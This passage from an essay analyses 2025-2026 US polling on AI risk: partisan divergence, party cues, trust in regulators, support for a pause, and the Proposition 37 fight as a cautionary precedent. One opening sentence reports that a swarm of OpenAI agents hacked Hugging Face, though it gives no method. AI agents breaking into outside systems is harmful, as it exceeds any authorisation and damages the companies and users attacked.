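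Even a large jump in September would not have shown that the warnings caused it. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and incidents like this helped prompt the warnings. Someone who lost trust that autumn could have been reacting to the hack, to their electricity bill, or to what Amodei wrote about such incidents.

In *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image*, Tangermann (2026) says the industry has alienated people with "fearmongering". He cites a Pew survey from June in which 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% in 2021. But he also says people like AI less as they learn about its effects on the environment, jobs, creativity and human connection. Those effects could explain the rise even if the industry's warnings had no influence.

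### Why liberals and conservatives have diverged

In 2023, liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned that AI might end humanity (42% and 45%). By 2026, concern had risen to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports another poll, taken from 18 to 21 September, in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious.

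Safety messaging alone can't easily explain why liberals became more worried than conservatives after 2023. Warnings became far more common, but conservatives were no more worried than before. Egalitarian values may have made liberals more receptive to warnings about rich companies building something dangerous, which would be consistent with the theory of cultural cognition, but liberals presumably held those values in 2023 too, when they were no more worried than conservatives.

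A better explanation is party cues, the signals politicians send about what their own and their opponents' supporters should think. Trump returned to office in January 2025 and made AI central to his economic plans. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of corporate reputations, OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, but 12 points higher in 2026 (Axios, 2026). Anthropic's partisan gap was one point in 2026. Both companies warn about AI, but Anthropic had infuriated the administration by refusing to lift safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The companies' different relations with Trump fit these figures better than their messages do.

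Trump's posts calling AI risk a hoax may have widened the partisan divide. In a YouGov (2026) poll from late May and early June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. By October, AP-NORC found that about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans thought it was developing too fast. Differences in the pollsters' methods could explain part of the change.

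Party cues don't explain everything, however. Trump's influence should have made conservatives less worried about extinction, but liberals' views changed instead. Liberals may have been reacting against a president they dislike, or warnings and events may have worried conservatives while Trump reassured them. Some people may also have changed whether they call themselves liberal or conservative since 2023. Two measurements three years apart can't distinguish between these explanations.

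Between Annenberg's two surveys, opposition to local data centres rose in both parties, from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans, despite Trump's support for building them. People can see a data centre and worry about its effect on their bills. They may rely more on politicians they trust when judging a forecast of extinction, because they can't check it in the same way.

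The divergence has not yet made safety rules a partisan cause. Public Citizen (2026), a campaign group, cites a 2025 Gallup finding that 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans would keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. In Annenberg's summer survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Politicians also sent mixed signals for a while. Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in 2025 to remove a bill's limits on state AI regulation, and that 17 Republican governors had opposed those limits.

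The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports whether respondents thought Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation and seven other issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought she would have. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight but still large, and the survey took place months before Trump's posts.

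### Who would enforce the rules?

Distrust of AI companies can increase demand for outside control only if people can think of an outsider they would prefer. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a pause, Americans most wanted international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations to decide how advanced AI develops. AI companies came fourth. When Verasight asked who should have the final say if the government and AI companies disagree about safety, 49% chose the government and 16% the companies, and 35% weren't sure.

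People can prefer the government to the companies without having much confidence in it. In a 2026 poll of voters, only 36% had at least some confidence in federal oversight of AI, although 57% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement did. That is another sign that trust in a regulator depends partly on who is president. In Morning Consult's survey, Americans trusted the federal government (a net score of −28) even less than AI companies (−14) to use AI responsibly. But that question was about using AI, and someone who doesn't want officials to run her benefits claim through a chatbot might still want them to inspect chatbots.

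Dissatisfaction with the government can also mean that people want more from it. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports that 74% of Americans in Quinnipiac's March poll thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% in 2025. In October, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Some of these people probably have the critical trust that Poortinga and Pidgeon described, while others may have given up on the government. Both groups would give the same answer if asked whether the government is doing well.

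Research on climate policy suggests that low trust in government matters most when a policy costs people money. Fairbrother, Johansson Sevä and Kulin (2019) found in a survey of 23 European countries that most people believed in human-caused climate change, but far fewer supported higher taxes on fossil fuels. Belief in climate change was more closely linked to support for the taxes among people who trusted politicians and political institutions. Douenne and Fabre (2022) surveyed people in France after the Yellow Vest protests, which began over fuel taxes. Most rejected a carbon tax even when the revenue would be shared equally among adults. They overestimated how much they would lose and doubted that the tax would help the environment.

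A law that makes AI companies test their models is different because the companies pay first, so a voter can support it without trusting the government with her own money. She might need more trust in the government if the law raised the price of software she uses at work or delayed a medical treatment, and the climate research would then be more relevant.

### When a popular idea becomes a law

Support for a pause in AI development varies greatly with the question. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until AI is proved safe, while 48% supported a pause in Politico's September 2026 poll. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose to slow down. The polls also differ in date and sponsor, but such varied results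 suggest that opinions about a pause aren't firm.

Quinnipiac's question about safety standards did mention one drawback, slower development, but it did not specify who would set the standards, what would happen to a model that failed, or who would lose money. Jain's poll showed that AI is not a priority for most voters. A politician could ignore the 86% of the public who support standards and lose few votes if most of those supporters choose a candidate for other reasons.

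Some likely objections have less force than one might expect. In Quinnipiac's poll, 69% agreed that staying ahead of China was important, but when Reuters/Ipsos made people choose, 73% thought it more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% to keep the United States ahead. Just Capital (2026) asked in August which effects of a pause would be a major problem, and 30% of Americans named job losses at AI companies and the firms that build their infrastructure, while 26% named a wider economic downturn. Daily AI users were more likely to name both problems, yet they supported a pause most strongly. This suggests that some support survives a reminder of the downsides, though Just Capital did not specify how large any of them would be.

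A campaign against a law would weaken support for it. In 2012 Californians voted on Proposition 37, which would have required labels on most genetically modified food. A September poll by the University of Southern California and the Los Angeles Times found 61% in favour and 25% against. Food and pesticide companies, including Monsanto, then spent about $46 million opposing the measure, roughly five times what its supporters spent. They ran advertisements warning that labels would raise a family's grocery bill by hundreds of dollars a year and mocking the proposal's exemptions. The proposition lost, with 48.6% of the vote.

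Voters could dislike Monsanto and still worry about their grocery bills. AI companies are unpopular too, and distrust of them might not protect a safety law if they could convince people that the law would leave them poorer or out of work. Supporters could test beforehand whether the law would stay popular by polling on a draft that names the regulator and the likely cost, and by including the best arguments against it in the poll.
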